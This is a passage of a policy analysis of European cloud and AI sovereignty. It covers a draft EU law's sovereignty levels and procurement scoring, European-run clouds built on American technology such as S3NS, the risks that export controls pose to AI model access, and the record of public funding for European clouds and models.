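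It is slightly less clear that API access counts as a cloud service. Under the EU's AI Act, a model becomes a system only when someone adds other components, such as a user interface. A supplier could argue that its API gives customers a bare model, which the recital excludes. The argument is weak, because the customer is also using the supplier's computers on demand, which fits the general definition of a cloud service. But a recital only guides how a law is interpreted, so it would be better if Parliament and the Council settled the point in one of the law's articles.

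At Level 1, an American developer would need a European establishment and would have to process requests on machines in the EU. The ministry's requests, the model's answers and the usage records would also have to stay there. Anthropic could still keep requests for 30 days, but only in the EU. The ministry could waive these rules if, for example, it wanted a new model that ran only in American data centres.

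At Level 2, the developer would have to show that the US government could not stop the service. Anthropic could not have shown this in June 2026. To pass, a developer would probably have to give a separate European operator its own copy of the weights and the right to keep running them. Even then, the operator might be violating an export control.

Level 3 excludes American developers as providers, but a European company could host their models. A developer that only licensed the weights, and never needed access to sensitive information, would probably not count as a subcontractor under the Level 3 rules.

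Excluding the model could allow a European host to offer an American or Chinese open-weight model at Level 4, the highest level of sovereignty. The host's software must be free from foreign control at that level, but the recital suggests that this rule does not extend to the weights. The draft does not make clear whether weights count as a software component, and an auditor might argue that they do.

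This result is defensible for data and continuity, but no level tests the model's behaviour, such as what it refuses or how it treats a politically sensitive question. The annexes mention documents that describe a model's version and training sources, but auditors would use them to check whether customers' data had leaked into training.

### Fifteen points out of 120

The draft also favours bids that strengthen European industry. When public bodies buy innovative cloud services or AI systems, they must give some credit for European added value, which covers European software, hardware and research, and the use of models developed in the EU. This is one of the few provisions under which a model's origin counts, and it applies even if the system runs on the buyer's own machines.

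The Commission suggests that European added value could count for at most 15 of 120 points, or 12.5%. The other 105 points would go to price, quality and the buyer's other criteria. A European bid that trails on those criteria can win only if its lead on added value is larger than the gap.

Suppose a ministry compares an American bid with two European ones:

| | American bid | First European bid | Second European bid |
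|---|---|---|---|
| Price and quality (105 points) | 92 | 80 | 84 |
| European added value (15 points) | 3 | 12 | 12 |
| Total | 95 | 92 | 96 |

Both European bids lead the American bid by 9 points on added value. The first loses because it trails by 12 points on price and quality, while the second trails by only 8 and wins. The added-value criterion could overcome a gap of just under 15 points at most, and only if the European bid received full marks for added value and the American bid received none. In practice the lead will often be smaller, since many European services run on American chips and some American companies do research in Europe.

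The criterion can let a European supplier win with a much higher price. For example, price might carry 40 of the 105 points, with the cheapest bid getting all 40 and a bid twice as expensive getting 20. If the bids are otherwise equal, a European supplier with a 9-point lead on added value could charge up to 29% more than its rival and still win. With a lead of the full 15 points, it could charge almost 60% more.

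For frontier models, the quality gap may be too large for a preference for European bids to matter. If one model finds twice as many security flaws as another in the ministry's tests, it could easily gain 25 or 30 points, and the European bid would lose despite the points for its origin. The preference is most useful for routine work such as summarising letters, where several models perform about equally well.

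The draft also requires that the criterion not be "decisive" for the award. The Commission presumably means that it must not outweigh price and performance, since any criterion that earns points can decide a close contest. A losing bidder could still challenge an award like the second case in the table in court, and a cautious ministry might avoid that risk by giving European added value only 2 or 3 points. The draft allows this because the suggested 15 points are a maximum and there is no minimum.

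### Objections to the proposal

Irion and Warso conclude that the Act is more likely to preserve the status quo than to help build an open European alternative. About 70% of public contracts would need only Level 1, which American subsidiaries can largely meet, and Level 2 might still admit them through "sovereign cloud" arrangements. If so, American companies could compete for around nine in ten contracts. Propp reports an OVHcloud estimate that European providers need 15% of public procurement reserved for them to reach a competitive size. Levels 3 and 4, the reserved part of the market, together cover less than 11% of contracts. The comparison is rough because sensitive contracts may be larger than average, but it suggests that the reserved share is too small to change Europe's position by itself.

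They also fear that the minimum will become a maximum. The draft requires bodies outside the field of public order to use services with Level 1. A library could presumably buy a Level 3 service, since it would also meet the Level 1 criteria. But if the library made Level 3 a condition of the tender, an American bidder could complain that the law requires only Level 1. The explanatory memorandum describes Level 1 as a minimum, and adding that word to the article would remove most of the problem.

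The Commission replies that most public services do not need the highest protection and that private companies in regulated industries tend to copy public requirements. The first point is convincing, for much the same reason that France limited SecNumCloud to its most sensitive data. The second may be true, but the French figures give it little support, because even public bodies bought few qualified services while they had a choice.

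Foreign companies make the opposite complaint. Technology associations from the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia have asked EU governments to make the draft non-discriminatory and open to trading partners. The law firm CMS's *Balancing sovereignty and innovation* similarly argues that Europe can improve its security without weakening competition. Propp, who also advises companies on transatlantic policy, compares the draft's levels with those of FedRAMP, the American government's security scheme for cloud services. Foreign companies can qualify for FedRAMP's highest level, but they could not qualify for the highest level under the European proposal.

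The Commission relies on an exception in the World Trade Organization's procurement agreement that lets members restrict access where necessary to protect public order, so the draft refers to public order repeatedly. Irion and Warso's first recommendation is to drop that threshold or at least define it broadly. This would reserve more contracts for European providers but make excluding foreign ones harder to defend under the agreement. Their more modest proposals, such as consultation on associated countries, do not carry this risk.

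They also want the assessment to include critical hardware. Dependence on foreign chips is a weakness that a cut-off would eventually expose. But if the highest levels required European AI chips, ministries might have no service left to buy. Requiring providers to disclose their chips and hold spare parts would be more realistic.

The rules could also keep governments from using the best AI models. This is unlikely for the roughly 70% of contracts at Level 1, provided that developers serve their models from Europe. The risk is greatest in defence, policing and cybersecurity, where the required level is high and a better model may matter most. A buyer there could invoke the exception for services with no comparable alternative, but some of its most sensitive work would then depend on a model that Washington can withdraw. It would be sensible to grant such exceptions only to buyers that have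 a tested replacement, even a weaker one. The draft does not require this for AI, although it asks governments to consider using several suppliers.

### Progress in Parliament and the Council

The proposal needs the agreement of the European Parliament and the Council of member state governments, and was still under debate in November 2026. The Council had asked for such a law in December 2025, with common criteria for sovereign clouds that address the reach of foreign laws. Complete rejection seems unlikely now that most of the northern sceptics have moved closer to France. Members of Parliament want the Act to give Europe more control over essential technologies and help its industry compete, according to Euronews' *EU lawmakers push to reduce Europe's dependence on foreign cloud providers* (2026). Their amendments may therefore make the draft stricter, while American companies lobby governments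 and the Commerce Department in Washington to soften it.

The Commission's budget plan assumes a start-up period from 2028 to 2030. If the law entered into force at the end of 2027, for instance, governments would have until the end of 2028 to assess their risks, and the last bodies required to change providers would do so around the end of 2029.

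## American technology run by European operators

Both SecNumCloud and the draft Act allow a compromise in which an American company supplies a cloud's software and a European company runs it. The customer gets many of the services it would otherwise rent from Google or Microsoft, while the staff who can access its data work for a European employer. But the operator still depends on new software from the United States, and European ownership does little to secure that supply.

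### How S3NS runs Google's software

S3NS is a joint venture between Thales and Google. *S3NS & Sovereignty* (Patience, 2026) reports that Thales holds the majority and Google about 20%, which would be below SecNumCloud's 24% limit for a single foreign shareholder. The company employs nearly 200 people in France, according to Thales' *S3NS receives SecNumCloud qualification*.

S3NS sells two products. CRYPT3NS runs on Google's machines in Europe, and S3NS manages the keys that encrypt the customer's data. PREMI3NS runs on separate machines that only S3NS operates. ANSSI's qualification of 17 December 2025 covers only PREMI3NS, so a buyer who remembers only the company's name could choose the product with weaker protection.

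PREMI3NS is separated from Google physically as well as legally. Le Monde (2022) reported that S3NS planned to buy its servers from Google and install them in separate rooms, run by S3NS employees, at three data centre sites that Google had announced near Paris. According to *IA de confiance avec S3NS* (2026), a guide that the consultancy Wavestone wrote with S3NS and Google, the operating and support staff are EU nationals who work in France, and Google has no access to customers' data or systems.

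According to the same guide, customers control their own encryption keys. A customer can therefore withdraw a key and make its stored files unreadable. The keys do not protect files that a program is using, so the customer must still trust S3NS's staff and Google's code.

If an American court ordered Google to produce a French ministry's files, Google could not retrieve them. The court could ask S3NS instead, but the company's managers told Patience that they would refuse because only European law binds them. Thales has subsidiaries in the United States, so S3NS must prevent them from accessing its customers' data. With that precaution, the arrangement protects well against the ordinary warrants that worried the French Senate.

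Qualification took longer than planned. In a written question that the Assemblée nationale published in 2022, a deputy expected the service no earlier than the second half of 2024. When ANSSI approved it, the decision covered more than twenty services, including databases and tools for running customers' own programs. Most of the qualified French services described earlier are much narrower.

The qualification does not automatically extend to other companies' software on the same machines. ANSSI's decision covers rented machines, software platforms and containers (programs packaged with everything they need to run), but not finished software. SAP and OpenText have agreed to offer their products on S3NS, and *Cloud de confiance* (Ducellier, 2026) reports that the American company ServiceNow is joining them. A ministry that needs a qualified version of ServiceNow would have to check for a separate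 approval.

### Inspecting Google's updates

If American law allowed an intelligence agency to make Google hide a function in an update, that function would still enter PREMI3NS with the rest of the code. S3NS therefore intercepts every update and sends it first to a "quarantine" environment that contains no customer data.

Victor Vuillard, S3NS's technical and security director, describes the inspection in Thales' article. Automated tools check each program file against a list of security criteria, then run the new version and compare its behaviour with that of the old one. After these tests, S3NS decides whether to install the update for customers. It can also audit the software more deeply because it has access to Google's source code, the form that programmers write and read.

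This method should catch a crude attack. If a storage program tried to contact an unknown address in Virginia, the comparison with the previous version would probably reveal it. A deliberate weakness that looks like an ordinary programming mistake would be much harder to find. S3NS processes about five million updated components a year, or nearly 14,000 a day, so its staff can read only a tiny part of the code themselves.

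Inspection also delays improvements. Before S3NS can offer a new Google service, it has to train staff, assess the service's security and obtain ANSSI's approval. Its chief executive, Cyprien Falque, told Patience that this used to take about six months and that he now expects it to take about one. Urgent security fixes have to move faster, because customers remain exposed to the flaw while the fix is in quarantine, but a shorter quarantine gives S3NS's engineers less time to find a hidden weakness.

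### If the updates stop

A cloud can be safe from foreign warrants and still fail if its American supplier stops sending software. In the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 31* (2026), Philippe Miltin, the head of the French cloud company Outscale, told the parliamentary inquiry that customers can be dependent in three ways. The dependence is legal when a foreign authority can demand data, operational when customers have no control over the people who run the machines, and technological when they build on proprietary software that is hard to leave.

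S3NS largely removes the first two but keeps the third. Miltin said that the qualification of the first hybrid cloud had moved the debate towards the risk of losing the service. He had an interest in saying this, because Outscale competes with S3NS and writes its own cloud software, but the distinction between spying and a cut-off is sound. The inquiry's final report, the Assemblée nationale's *Rapport fait au nom de la commission d’enquête sur les dépendances structurelles* (2026), also treats the two as separate threats, and lists the interruption of updates as a vulnerability in its own right.

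If Washington barred Google from supplying S3NS, PREMI3NS would probably still work the next day, because S3NS runs the machines and, according to Vuillard, Google has helped it remove all its dependencies on the rest of Google's systems. Customers might notice nothing for weeks except a lack of new functions.

The first serious problem would probably be a security flaw. Google would repair it in its own cloud, and attackers could study the repair to learn how to break into any system that lacked it. S3NS would have to write its own fix. Access to the source code makes this possible in principle, but a company of 200 people cannot maintain for long software that thousands of Google engineers develop. Later, servers would fail and S3NS would run out of spare parts. The cloud would become less safe each month, until S3NS or ANSSI decided that customers should leave.

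SecNumCloud addresses part of this by requiring operating autonomy. But ANSSI's decision on S3NS does not mention a loss of updates, and neither the decision nor Thales' article gives the number of months PREMI3NS could run without Google. A buyer should ask S3NS for that number and the test behind it. A useful test would cut off Google's updates, spare parts and engineers together, then have S3NS repair a serious flaw from the source code. Disconnecting the cloud for a few weeks would show much less, since computers usually keep running when nobody changes anything.

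How long the cloud could keep running matters because customers would need that time to move. Alice & Bob, a French company that builds quantum computers, began evaluating S3NS in mid-2025 and plans to finish moving there in early 2027. By March 2026 it was running four of about 15 internal services on S3NS. Its engineers already knew Google's technology and found the change fairly easy. A ministry leaving S3NS in a crisis would be moving to unfamiliar technology, at the same time as every other customer. If the cloud could keep running for only six months, an unprepared ministry would probably run out of time.

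Customers can shorten the move by choosing services that are easy to transfer. Programs in containers are fairly portable if the customer manages them with Kubernetes, an open-source system that many clouds offer. Analyses written for BigQuery, Google's own data service, take more work to move. But services like BigQuery are a main reason to choose S3NS over a simpler French cloud.

### Bleu, Delos and Amazon's own sovereign cloud

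Microsoft has two similar partnerships. Orange and Capgemini own Bleu, which runs Microsoft's technology in France, and SAP owns Delos, which does the same for the German public sector. Amazon kept ownership of its European Sovereign Cloud and separated it from the rest of its network.

| | S3NS | Bleu | Delos | European Sovereign Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Thales, with a minority stake for Google | Orange and Capgemini | SAP | Amazon |
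| Technology | Google | Microsoft | Microsoft | Amazon |
| Status | SecNumCloud qualification since December 2025 | Past milestone 1 of SecNumCloud | Planned host of OpenAI for Germany | On sale since January 2026 |

Bleu closely resembles S3NS, except that Microsoft is only a licensor and holds no shares. Abilian, a French software company that has published a scorecard of cloud providers, notes that Microsoft has no operational access to Bleu's systems. It gives Bleu the highest marks for rejecting foreign demands for data and for protection against export controls, but it has low confidence in the second mark, which it bases partly on the comparison with S3NS. That mark deserves little weight, because keeping Microsoft's staff away from the data does not ensure that Microsoft will keep supplying updates.

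The scorecard also cites Bleu passing milestone 1. A provider can still fail to qualify after that, so a French ministry with sensitive data should check that Bleu is on ANSSI's current list of qualified services before signing a contract.

Amazon launched its European sovereign cloud in January 2026, according to the consultancy Margo, which describes the approach as technical autarky. In a question published by the Assemblée nationale in 2024, a deputy had described the planned service as physically and logically separate from Amazon's other regions. Amazon now advertises it with statements from customers and resellers, including the head of Arvato Systems, who praises its immediate availability for sectors such as healthcare.

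Separation makes it harder for Amazon staff in Seattle to read data stored in Germany. But Amazon controls its European subsidiary, so a CLOUD Act warrant might still reach the data. Amazon could argue in court that its technical barriers prevent it from complying. Google would have a simpler argument in the case of S3NS, because it does not run the service.

Amazon's arrangement may keep its software up to date more reliably in normal times. The same corporate group writes and runs the software, so there is no licence between separate companies that could expire or end in a dispute over money. But if the US government forbade Amazon to supply its European subsidiary, Amazon would have to obey, and the subsidiary would face the same shortage of updates as S3NS.

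### Closed models in a European-run cloud

A developer could in principle deliver a frontier model to such an operator the way Google delivers its other software, but even S3NS has had to wait for Google's own model, Gemini. According to Wavestone's February 2026 guide, Gemini was available only through an API on Google's public cloud. In March, S3NS told Patience that its first catalogue of ready-made AI services on PREMI3NS, due in the second half of the year, would contain only open models, and that Gemini would follow at some point.

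For now, the guide recommends running open-weight models such as Gemma, Mistral or Llama on PREMI3NS. S3NS rents the necessary Nvidia chips in groups of eight, which Alice & Bob found expensive for small jobs. The guide also suggests trying ideas on Google's public cloud and then moving them to the qualified one. This works for ordinary programs but can mislead a ministry building an AI assistant. If the ministry tests the assistant with Gemini and then runs it with Gemma, it needs to repeat the tests, because its officials will use a different model from the one it tested.

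Kaltheuner and Saari (2026), in *How AI Keeps Europe Hooked on US Cloud*, find that the most capable closed models, such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, are not available for European cloud companies to host. The developers distribute these models through Amazon, Microsoft and Google, on which they depend for money and computing power. Fear that someone might steal the weights is probably another reason.

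The most prominent planned exception is in Germany. In September 2025, SAP announced OpenAI for Germany, a public-sector service planned for launch in 2026 that Delos would host on Microsoft's technology (SAP, 2025). Kaltheuner and Saari put "sovereign" in quotation marks and object that the service runs on Microsoft's Azure cloud. Their description doesn't clearly distinguish a data centre that Microsoft runs from one where Delos runs Microsoft's software, a difference that matters a great deal for access to data. But they are right that the plan depends on two American suppliers, OpenAI for the model and Microsoft for the cloud technology.

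How much such a service protects a ministry depends mainly on where the weights are. If Delos only passed requests on to machines run by OpenAI or Microsoft, those companies could read them, as with any other API. If Delos ran a copy of the weights in its own data centre, the requests could stay in Germany. OpenAI might still encrypt the copy and let it run only on approved machines, under a licence that needs regular renewal. Delos could then use the weights only as long as OpenAI agreed. The announcement's references to sovereignty cannot replace a contract that specifies where the weights are, who can unlock them and what happens when the licence ends.

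Hyperight's *Capgemini and Google Cloud Expand Sovereign AI Partnership* reports that the French company Capgemini may now operate an "air-gapped" version of Google's cloud, with no connection to the public internet. The partnership also covers Gemini Enterprise, Google's AI product for organisations. A customer that wants both should check that the model itself is installed in the isolated cloud, because a machine there cannot call a model on Google's servers.

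European-run clouds will usually get new models late. Even if a developer delivers its newest version at once, the operator has to inspect and install it, and may need a new approval. S3NS now expects to take one month to add new services. The American order on Fable 5 came three days after the model's release, so S3NS customers would not yet have had the model. They would have kept using an older one and lost nothing. The delay matters little for summarising documents and may even be an advantage. It would matter more to a cyber defence agency, because attackers may already be using the newer model.

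### What an export control would do

A European owner offers less protection against an American export control than against an American warrant. A warrant goes to a company, so it matters who owns the company and who can access the files. Export rules apply to the technology itself, and can still cover American software after it leaves the country, whoever owns the machines it runs on.

An export order would require the developer to stop delivering new versions to a European-run cloud immediately. Its engineers would probably have to stop helping the operator fix faults, since technical advice can count as a controlled export. Whether the copy already in Europe could keep running would depend on the order's wording. A ban on deliveries might not cover it, but a ban on access by foreigners, like that of June 2026, could.

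An operator that left the model running would risk American penalties. S3NS or Delos would risk more, because a dispute with Washington could also endanger the software that runs their whole cloud. Most operators would probably switch the model off, or at least ask their government for protection before refusing to do so. But someone in Europe would make that decision and the ministry would have some time to react, whereas with API access the service would simply stop.

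Sanctions on individual customers are easier to resist. A European operator can keep a sanctioned judge's account open as long as no American company has to help. The operator would still need to check whether its licence allows this.

### One assistant in three set-ups

A transport ministry that receives 20,000 objections to a planned railway line might build an assistant that reads them, groups similar complaints and drafts a summary for officials. The supplier's four powers would vary depending on where the model runs.

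| Supplier's power | Foreign API | Closed foreign model in a European-run cloud | Open-weight model on the ministry's machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the service | Yes, within hours | Partly, by ending the licence or the supply of new versions | No, but it can withhold new versions |
| Read the data | Yes | No, if the weights and requests stay with the operator | No |
| Change price and terms | Yes | Yes, when the contract comes up for renewal | Only for future versions |
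| Change behaviour | Yes, at any time | Only through a version that the operator installs | No, though the developer's original choices remain |

With a foreign API, the ministry's software sends each objection to the supplier's machines, including the names and addresses of people who oppose the government's plan. If an order like the one in June 2026 arrived on a Friday evening, officials would find on Monday that the assistant had stopped or that an older model was answering. The ministry could switch to another supplier within a day if it had prepared. It would find it harder to notice if the supplier adjusted the model and the summaries began giving less space to angry letters.

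If a closed foreign model runs in a European-run cloud, the objections go to the operator's data centre, where the developer cannot see them. The operator technically can, so the ministry must now trust a European supplier instead of a foreign one. The assistant would probably still be running on the Monday after the order, while the operator's lawyers read it.

The ministry's bargaining position may get worse. Several hyperscalers often sell the same model through an API, but perhaps only one European operator would have a licence to host it. That operator and the model's developer could both raise their prices.

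The ministry does gain some control over the model's behaviour, because the operator can hold back a new version while officials test it on old objections. Officials would have to run these tests themselves, because an inspection like S3NS's checks for hidden connections and security weaknesses, and would pass a secure model whose answers had become dismissive of protesters.

If the ministry runs an open-weight model on its own machines, the model will still work on the Monday after the order, and the ministry can keep the same version until the railway is built. But it has to protect the machines from attackers and employ people who can repair them at night. It may also have to accept a weaker model, though grouping similar complaints is a fairly undemanding task.

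The second set-up is hard to justify for this assistant, because the objections contain personal details but few secrets, and officials could read a sample by hand if the system failed for three weeks. Either an API with a tested replacement or an open-weight model would probably be enough. A European-run cloud makes more sense for a prosecutor's office with confidential files and a task that open-weight models handle badly.

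Such an office should still prepare for the loss of the closed model. It could install an open-weight model on the same operator's chips and test both models, so that a reduced service would be ready if the licence ended. If the order also cut off updates to the cloud software, the fallback would last only as long as the operator could keep the cloud secure without them. The office would therefore also need a copy of the open weights and its data on machines that run without Google's or Microsoft's software.

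## Public money for European clouds and European models

In 2009 France started a programme called Andromède to finance a French alternative to American clouds. It produced two companies with very few customers, and after it failed, France accepted clouds like S3NS, which use American technology but have a European operator. European governments now also pay for AI models and the data centres used to train them, and some of the reasons Andromède failed apply to these investments too.

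### Andromède, Cloudwatt and Numergy

In October 2011 Jean-Christophe Lagarde, a deputy in the Assemblée nationale, described the plan in a written question to the government (*Question écrite n° 119124*). The telecoms company Orange, the defence company Thales and the software maker Dassault Systèmes would form a joint company to compete with American cloud providers and keep French data out of reach of the Patriot Act, an American surveillance law. The state would invest €135 million through the Caisse des Dépôts, a public investment institution, and the private partners would invest €150 million.

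Before the company was set up, the partners disagreed and divided the money between two projects, according to France-IX's *A page is turning for the French sovereign cloud*. In 2012 Orange and Thales founded Cloudwatt, while the telecoms company SFR and the computer maker Bull founded Numergy. The state promised each company €75 million for a third of its shares, so each had a planned capital of about €225 million.

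Cloudwatt and Numergy promised combined sales of nearly €1 billion for 2017, according to Cloud Temple's *Sovereign cloud*. For 2014, Cloudwatt announced sales of €2 million and Numergy announced €6 million, most of which came from its main shareholder, SFR. To meet the target, the two would have had to multiply their sales by five in each of the next three years. Cloud Temple sells competing services, but the two companies published these figures themselves.

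In March 2015 Orange bought out the state and Thales in Cloudwatt. When the government announced the sale, it promised to keep investing in Numergy and praised its "competitive" offer (Direction générale des Entreprises, *L'Etat annonce l'acquisition par Orange de sa participation dans Cloudwatt*, 2015). Seven months later Numergy entered reorganisation proceedings (Franklin, *Four law firms line up on Numericable-SFR's acquisition*). That December SFR's parent company bought the Caisse des Dépôts' 33% stake in Numergy and the 20% stake held by Atos, which had taken over Bull (Bryan, Garnier & Co, *Numericable-SFR completed the acquisition of stakes in Numergy*, 2015).

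Cloudwatt, part of a programme meant to free France from American technology, closed at the start of February 2020. *Cloudwatt to Close Service in February 2020* (Maleval, 2019) reported that Orange offered the remaining customers a platform built with software and servers from Huawei, a Chinese company.

The state promised €150 million, and this is the figure usually given for its loss. According to Cloud Temple, the finance ministry gave assurances that less than half of the money had been spent by early 2015, which Cloud Temple took to mean more than €65 million. The state then put more money into Numergy, and Orange paid it something for its Cloudwatt shares, so the final loss is uncertain.

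### Why so few customers bought French

Many critics blamed the splitting of the money between two companies. Cloudwatt and Numergy sold much the same service, renting out machines in French data centres, and each paid for its own equipment, engineers and sales staff. In *Pourquoi il faut fusionner d’urgence Cloudwatt et Numergy*, Leroy Fleuriot (2014) called for an immediate merger because one strong sovereign cloud would be better than two weak ones. By the following March, it was probably too late to merge them. According to Business Cloud News's *Orange confirms Cloudwatt acquisition* (2015), SFR and Bull had new owners, who would have found a deal with Orange awkward.

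A merger would have saved money, but a lack of money was not yet the main problem if more than half of the state's share was still unspent. With sales of €8 million, a merged company would have had 0.2% of the French cloud market, which Leroy Fleuriot expected to reach €4.1 billion in 2014.

Cloudwatt's product was a more serious weakness. The company did not launch commercially until July 2014, according to CIO's *Orange looks to take over struggling French cloud*, and it offered little beyond virtual servers. René Büst, an analyst at Crisp Research, said providers selling only infrastructure would struggle because customers were more interested in the services that run on it. A hospital that wanted a managed database could rent one from Amazon, but at Cloudwatt it would have had to rent a machine, install the database and find someone to maintain it.

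Cloudwatt could not compensate with a lower price or charge extra for being French. Its head, Didier Renard, explained that anyone renting out basic machines had to follow Amazon's prices, and that Cloudwatt did so despite high fixed costs (Cheminat, 2014, *Livrer 10 000 VM sur notre offre Cloud à la fin 2014*). Its smallest Linux machine cost €0.035 an hour, or about €307 a year. If Cloudwatt had reached its goal of 10,000 virtual machines with only this type, all running nonstop, it would have brought in around €3 million a year. The smallest Windows machines, at €0.133 an hour, would have brought in less than €12 million. Larger machines cost more, but even at the price of the smallest Windows machine, Cloudwatt would have needed over 400,000 machines to reach half of the sales promised for 2017.

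A large public contract could have given the companies time to improve, but the government had declined to promise one. In its November 2011 reply to Lagarde, it explained that the state was investing alongside private partners in projects it expected to be profitable. It added that its own purchases would follow procurement law and that nothing suggested Andromède's offer would be the best. This position was legally correct and protected ministries from a bad purchase, but it meant the state financed new suppliers without knowing whether it would ever buy from them.

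Ministries could also have used their own data centres. Lagarde had pointed to thousands of underused servers there and proposed a cloud run "by the state for the state". The government answered that ministries were already working on sharing spare capacity. Years later the state built what Lagarde wanted, though again as two clouds. The finance and interior ministries opened their own clouds, Nubo and Pi, to the rest of the administration, at a cost of about €55 million according to a report debated in the Assemblée nationale in March 2026.

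Cloud Temple blames the decision to create new companies when France already had smaller cloud providers with working products. It has a stake in this argument, but the success of OVHcloud, which was not one of Andromède's founders, supports it. OVHcloud had spent years learning what customers would pay for, while Cloudwatt and Numergy had their capital and sales targets before they had a product.

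### A larger subsidy for 19 companies

France continued to subsidise the supply of cloud services. The French government's *Stratégie nationale* (2021) set aside €537 million to develop French cloud products, from research to sale. The EU then combined several countries' subsidies in an Important Project of Common European Interest (IPCEI), a legal form that lets governments support research and first industrial use more generously than state aid rules normally allow.

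The European Commission (2023) approved the cloud project, IPCEI-CIS, on 5 December 2023. France, Germany, Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands, Poland and Spain may contribute up to €1.2 billion, and the Commission expected €1.4 billion of private investment to follow. The money goes to 19 companies, each with one project. DCD's *EU to spend €1.2bn funding European cloud and Edge efforts* lists Deutsche Telekom, Orange, SAP, Telefónica and several much smaller firms among them. More than 90 other organisations are indirect partners.

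The companies want to connect large data centres with "edge" computers rather than copy Amazon. Edge computers process data close to where it arises, for instance in a factory or beside a mobile phone mast. A camera that checks car doors for scratches could then get an answer in a few thousandths of a second without sending its pictures across Europe. The European Commission's *Commission approves up to €1.2 billion support by 7 Member States* (2023) lists separate strands of work on the infrastructure, the software that connects it, tools for processing data, and applications. The connecting software is to be open source, as the European Commission's *IPCEI Next Generation Cloud Infrastructure and Services boost Europe’s Digital Decade* explains, so companies outside the project will be able to use it too.

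The project has delivered little that a ministry could buy. The reference version of the software is not due until the end of 2027. OpenNebula, a Spanish member, has led work on Virt8ra, a test network that links the data centres of several European providers. The network shows that these links work, but it is not evidence that customers want them.

The subsidy is also thinly spread, averaging €63 million per company, less than France promised either Cloudwatt or Numergy. Even with the expected private money, the total is about what American providers invest in Europe in three and a half weeks. Sharing the software should at least prevent some of the duplication that weakened Andromède. But like the grants for Gaia-X's pilots, the aid pays companies to develop services without obliging anyone to use them.

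### Mistral and the public model projects

Mistral, founded in Paris in 2023, got much further with private money than Cloudwatt did with public money. *Europe races to close AI gap with the US* (Kaufmann, 2026) reports that in September 2025 Mistral announced investments of around €1.7 billion at a valuation of nearly €12 billion. ASML, the Dutch maker of machines for printing computer chips, holds about 11%. A valuation is only investors' forecast of future profits, and Andromède's founders also had impressive forecasts, but Mistral's investors could try its models before investing.

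The French state has also become a customer. In January 2026 the armed forces ministry announced a framework agreement that lets the forces and several public research bodies use Mistral's models. Such an agreement sets the terms for later orders but does not necessarily guarantee their number. Bernhard Rohleder, head of the German digital industry association Bitkom, told Kaufmann that AI companies need the government as an "anchor customer", one whose early and reliable orders help a supplier grow.

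Other projects depend mainly on public money. OpenEuroLLM, which began in February 2025 with a budget of €37.4 million, brings together 20 universities, companies and computing centres to build open models for Europe's languages. In Switzerland, two technical universities and the national supercomputing centre released the Apertus model in September 2025. They published its weights, its training method and the means to reconstruct its training data, so a government can study how they made it. In June 2026, the research institutes DFKI in Germany and Inria in France were about to agree on a joint AI centre, which was to start work by the end of the year.

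The AI gigafactories are a much bigger undertaking. The Commission announced them in February 2025 as very large data centres for training advanced models, with about 100,000 specialised chips each. It wanted to raise €20 billion of public and private money and later spoke of up to five sites. By June 2025 it had received 76 expressions of interest in hosting a gigafactory, but these don't measure customer demand. A year later Kaltheuner and Saari found that funding gaps, uncertain demand and governance difficulties were holding the plan back.

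OpenAI's own announcements from 2025 give a rough idea of the scale in the United States:

| | Money | Computing power |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEuroLLM | €37.4 million | Time on public supercomputers |
| Mistral | €1.7 billion raised in September 2025 | About 18,000 advanced chips planned in June 2025 |
| Gigafactories | €20 billion planned | Up to 500,000 chips at five sites |
| OpenAI | Up to $40 billion in a round announced in March 2025 | More than a million chips expected by the end of 2025 |

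One OpenAI funding round was about 20 times the size of Mistral's and about a thousand times OpenEuroLLM's whole budget. All the planned gigafactories together would have half as many chips as OpenAI expected to have running before construction began on the first of them. These comparisons are approximate, because chips differ in power and a funding round pays for salaries and losses as well as computers. OpenAI has presumably grown since then.

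The gap also appears in individual models. Training takes roughly six calculations for each weight and each token, a token being a word or part of a word in the training text. The larger Apertus model has 70 billion weights and learned from about 15 trillion tokens:

6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6.3 × 10²⁴ calculations

The American company Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, more than a year before Apertus. Meta's model has 405 billion weights and was trained on a similar amount of text to Apertus, so it took nearly six times as much computation. Apertus may still be good enough for sorting letters or translating forms, but a public project with that much less computing power is unlikely to produce a frontier model.

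### How European AI can strengthen American clouds

Governments could respond by spending more on data centres for developers and on incentives for companies to adopt AI. Kaltheuner and Saari argue that this may deepen Europe's dependence on Amazon, Microsoft and Google.

If a government pays small companies to adopt AI and they choose the best-known closed models, part of the money goes to an American developer and part to the hyperscaler that runs its model. Suppose a start-up spends 40 cents of every euro it earns on access to a model. A €10 million programme to buy its product would send €4 million to the model's supplier. The supplier can invest that income in its next model, making European alternatives look even weaker.

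The argument about supply depends on the difference between training a model and running it. Training takes large numbers of the newest chips in one place for a few months. Running a model for the public takes machines near the users that can respond immediately at any hour. A gigafactory is designed for training. A European company could train its model there and then rent machines from Amazon to serve its customers, so it would still be dependent, but at a later stage. Kaltheuner and Saari call the failure to plan for this "handover blindness".

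European clouds could run the models instead, but they would have to buy expensive chips before they had customers for them. The hyperscalers take a smaller risk because they can use spare chips for their own products. European providers therefore mostly offer smaller or older open-weight models, which attract fewer customers. In June 2026 the largest model at the German provider IONOS was Llama 3.1 405B, by then almost two years old. The French provider Scaleway was further ahead, offering a model that had been close to the frontier in late 2025.

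A public data centre built to run models faces the same risk of standing empty. The companies most able to fill it are American AI developers, so Europe might end up subsidising their computing. Kaltheuner and Saari cite the Italian data centre company Apto, which turned to a large AI company as its main client. Apto is the only data centre investment in the European Investment Fund's infrastructure portfolio.

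DeepL, a translation company from Cologne, shows how strong this market pressure is. It trains its own models in Sweden and used to advertise that it processed customers' texts only on its own servers. In April 2026 it told paying customers that it would also use Amazon's cloud. Kaltheuner and Saari think it had little choice. Multinational customers want the same fast service everywhere, and sending data from Asia to Sweden and back takes too long for live voice translation. DeepL was also preparing to go public, and a large debt for new data centres would have been unwelcome. Amazon's online marketplace also let it reach companies that already buy software there.

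The Swedish company Lovable depends on American suppliers more deeply. Its software builds websites and apps from customers' descriptions in ordinary words. Kaltheuner and Saari (2026) report in *Europe’s AI Sovereignty Problem Runs Far Deeper Than Frontier Access* that Lovable is worth $6.6 billion but sends its users' requests to models from Anthropic and Google. An investment fund owned by Google's parent company led Lovable's latest funding round. In June 2026 Lovable said it expected its use of Google's cloud to increase fivefold. Two months earlier, images had appeared online that seemed to show Anthropic testing its own app builder, which would make it a direct competitor to Lovable as well as a supplier.

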